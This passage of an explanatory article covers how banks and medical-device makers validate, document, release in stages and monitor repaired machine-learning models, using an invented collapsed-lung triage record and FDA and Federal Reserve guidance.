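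The old guidance called for validation of material changes. The new guidance drops that provision and only lists the frequency and scope of changes among the factors that affect when and how a bank validates a model. Banks should generally validate a model before its first use, but an urgent need can justify using it earlier. The bank should then tell users about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. For example, a bank repairing a discriminatory model might use the new version only for small loans until it has been validated.

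The reviewers should have enough expertise to challenge the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to force changes. The Federal Reserve considers the rigour of the review more important than the reviewers' place in the organisation. A colleague from another team could therefore validate a repair, but the people who made it shouldn't be the only ones to check it.

Banks remain responsible for models they buy, even if the supplier withholds the code and training data. When a supplier sends a repaired version, the bank should run the old and new versions on its own past applications and compare the decisions, the errors and the reasons for refusal. If the bank customises the model, it should document and justify the adjustments.

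The guidance isn't binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also doesn't cover independent lenders, because it addresses banks.

EU rules are stricter for models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. The Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks to get a supervisor's permission for material changes to these models and to notify the supervisor of other changes. The ratings used in the calculation must also play an essential part in the bank's lending decisions, so a fairness repair to the rating model can fall under these rules. Whether a change is material depends partly on how much it changes the capital requirement. A repair could change the decisions on many applicants but barely affect that requirement, so the bank still needs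 its own fairness tests even if the supervisor gives permission. A model used only to accept or refuse applicants doesn't need this permission.

### The release record

Regulators ask for different documents, but a team can keep one record of each repair and draw on it for all of them. The example below is for the collapsed-lung model. **Every detail in it is invented.**

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
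| Failure | Version 3.1 moves suspicious X-rays to the top of the radiologist's queue. It caught 73 of 104 collapsed lungs (70%) in patients without a chest drain, compared with 99% in patients with one. |
| Specification | Sensitivity above 95% without a drain, judged by the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval. At most 50 extra false alarms for each extra case caught. |
| Repair method | Fine-tuning on 600 collapsed lungs without a drain and 6,000 other X-rays. |
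| Weights changed | 2.1 million of 7 million, all in the last block of layers. Digital fingerprints identify the old and new files. Both run in 16-bit arithmetic. |
| Proof or test evidence | No proof. Version 3.2 missed none of 80 cases without a drain, from two hospitals that supplied no repair data, so the interval starts at 95.5%. On 20,000 consecutive X-rays it caught six more cases overall and raised 240 more false alarms, or 40 per extra case. |
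| Known regressions | On the 20,000 X-rays, two newly missed cases, both with a drain, and 410 new false alarms, while 170 old false alarms disappeared. The negative flip rate is 2.1%. New false alarms are most common on images from portable machines. |
| Approval | The repair matches the second planned change in the authorised control plan. The head of quality and a radiologist from outside the repair team signed the release. |
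| Rollback | Version 3.1 stays available for 90 days. If a hospital returns to it, staff must again treat a low-priority X-ray as possibly showing a collapsed lung. |

Suppliers have more reason to leave out the regressions entry than any other, but users need it most. A hospital that relies heavily on portable machines might sensibly delay the update. The entry should also mention the two newly missed patients, although both had drains, which suggests that doctors had already found the problem.

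### Staged release and monitoring

The acceptance tests use stored data, so they can't reveal faults in the installation or changes in the patients. A staged release limits the harm from both. It can start once the repaired model has passed every acceptance test.

First, the new model scores each X-ray while the old one still controls the queue. Engineers check that the new model gives a set of reference images the same scores as it did in the laboratory, and radiologists review cases on which the two models disagree. Next, a few hospitals, including some with many portable machines, start using the new model. The rest follow if it works well there.

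The number of relevant cases should determine the length of each stage. In the invented record, 24 of the 20,000 X-rays showed a collapsed lung without a drain. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would see about one such case every eight days, so a two-week trial there would provide almost no evidence about the repair. Twenty hospitals of that size would need about 30 days to see 72 cases.

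False alarms are common enough to monitor weekly. If tests suggest that the model wrongly flags 8% of healthy patients, a hospital with 700 healthy patients a week should expect 56 false alarms. More than 77 in a week, which is three standard deviations higher, should trigger an investigation because chance alone would rarely produce so many.

The team also needs a separate threshold for rolling back the repaired model. Eight or more misses in 72 cases is a reasonable trigger, because a model with a true sensitivity of 95% would miss that many only about 3% of the time, whereas the old model would miss about 21. A lower threshold would catch a bad repair sooner but would also undo more good ones. The team learns about these misses because radiologists still read every X-ray. A hospital that lets the model clear patients on its own would have to pay someone to read a sample of the X-rays it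 cleared.

| Model | Investigate if | Roll back or stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | False alarms at one hospital exceed 77 in a week | It misses eight of the first 72 cases without a drain, or returns undefined scores |
| Pedestrians at dusk | The car brakes for empty roads more often than in testing | It misses a pedestrian in its path whom the old model detects on the same recording |
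| Personal loans | The ratio of approval rates falls below the tested value | Refusal letters give reasons from the wrong version, or matched applicants get different decisions |

Rolling back to the old weights also brings back the old fault. The car maker would again have to stop its cars from driving at dusk. A lender may have no lawful version to return to, in which case it should send applications to human underwriters. Each team should prepare its fallback before the release and practise switching to it.

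FDA also asks makers whether they will rerun stored patient data on an updated model and tell patients about clinically important differences. Rerunning the data is especially useful after a repair to a model that was missing disease. Running version 3.2 on last month's low-priority X-rays could identify a patient whose collapsed lung both the old model and the radiologist missed.

### Do pre-approved changes speed up fixes or weaken review?

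FDA argues that planned changes let makers improve devices repeatedly with less paperwork, and that safety doesn't suffer because its reviewers have already examined the tests. A fix for a foreseen problem can reach patients as soon as it passes those tests. But the maker runs the tests and judges the results, and FDA doesn't check them before release.

A second objection is that a plan for one device can't cover everything connected to it. Gerke and colleagues argued in a 2020 paper, which FDA's guidance cites, that regulators should assess the whole system in which medical software operates. In a hypothetical example from Schnurr, a hospital uses one model to estimate the risk of surgery and another, from a different supplier, to monitor patients afterwards. The second model raises alarms earlier for patients whom the first rates as high-risk. The first supplier releases a planned update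 that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly people. Suppose an 82-year-old's estimated risk falls from 12% to 8%, just below the high-risk threshold. The second model now waits longer before raising an alarm for this patient, although nobody has changed or retested it.

The FDA asks makers how they will test an update's effects on connected equipment. But a maker may not know what each hospital has connected to its model, so hospitals need to hear about planned updates early enough to run their own tests.

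Schnurr doesn't oppose planned changes, but he notes that providers can choose how broadly to define their original assessment, which gives them an incentive to include as many future changes as possible. His paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, though he is solely responsible for the paper's conclusions.

The evidence on both sides is thin. The examples in FDA's 2024 guidance are hypothetical, and so is Schnurr's hospital. A better study would compare devices with and without plans on how long faults take to fix once discovered, and on how much harm is reported afterwards.

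Waymo needed no permission to release its fix in the school-bus recall, and violations continued afterwards. A slower review might not have prevented them, since at least one involved a remote assistant's mistake. But the case shows that a quick release can leave the public exposed if the maker hasn't found every cause.

Planned changes are easiest to defend for narrow repairs like the one in the invented record, where the maker can describe the failure and set the pass marks years in advance. The case for them would be stronger if makers also had to publish the test results for each update. The FDA recommends that device labels summarise current performance after an update, but the recommendation isn't binding, and makers can withhold trade secrets.
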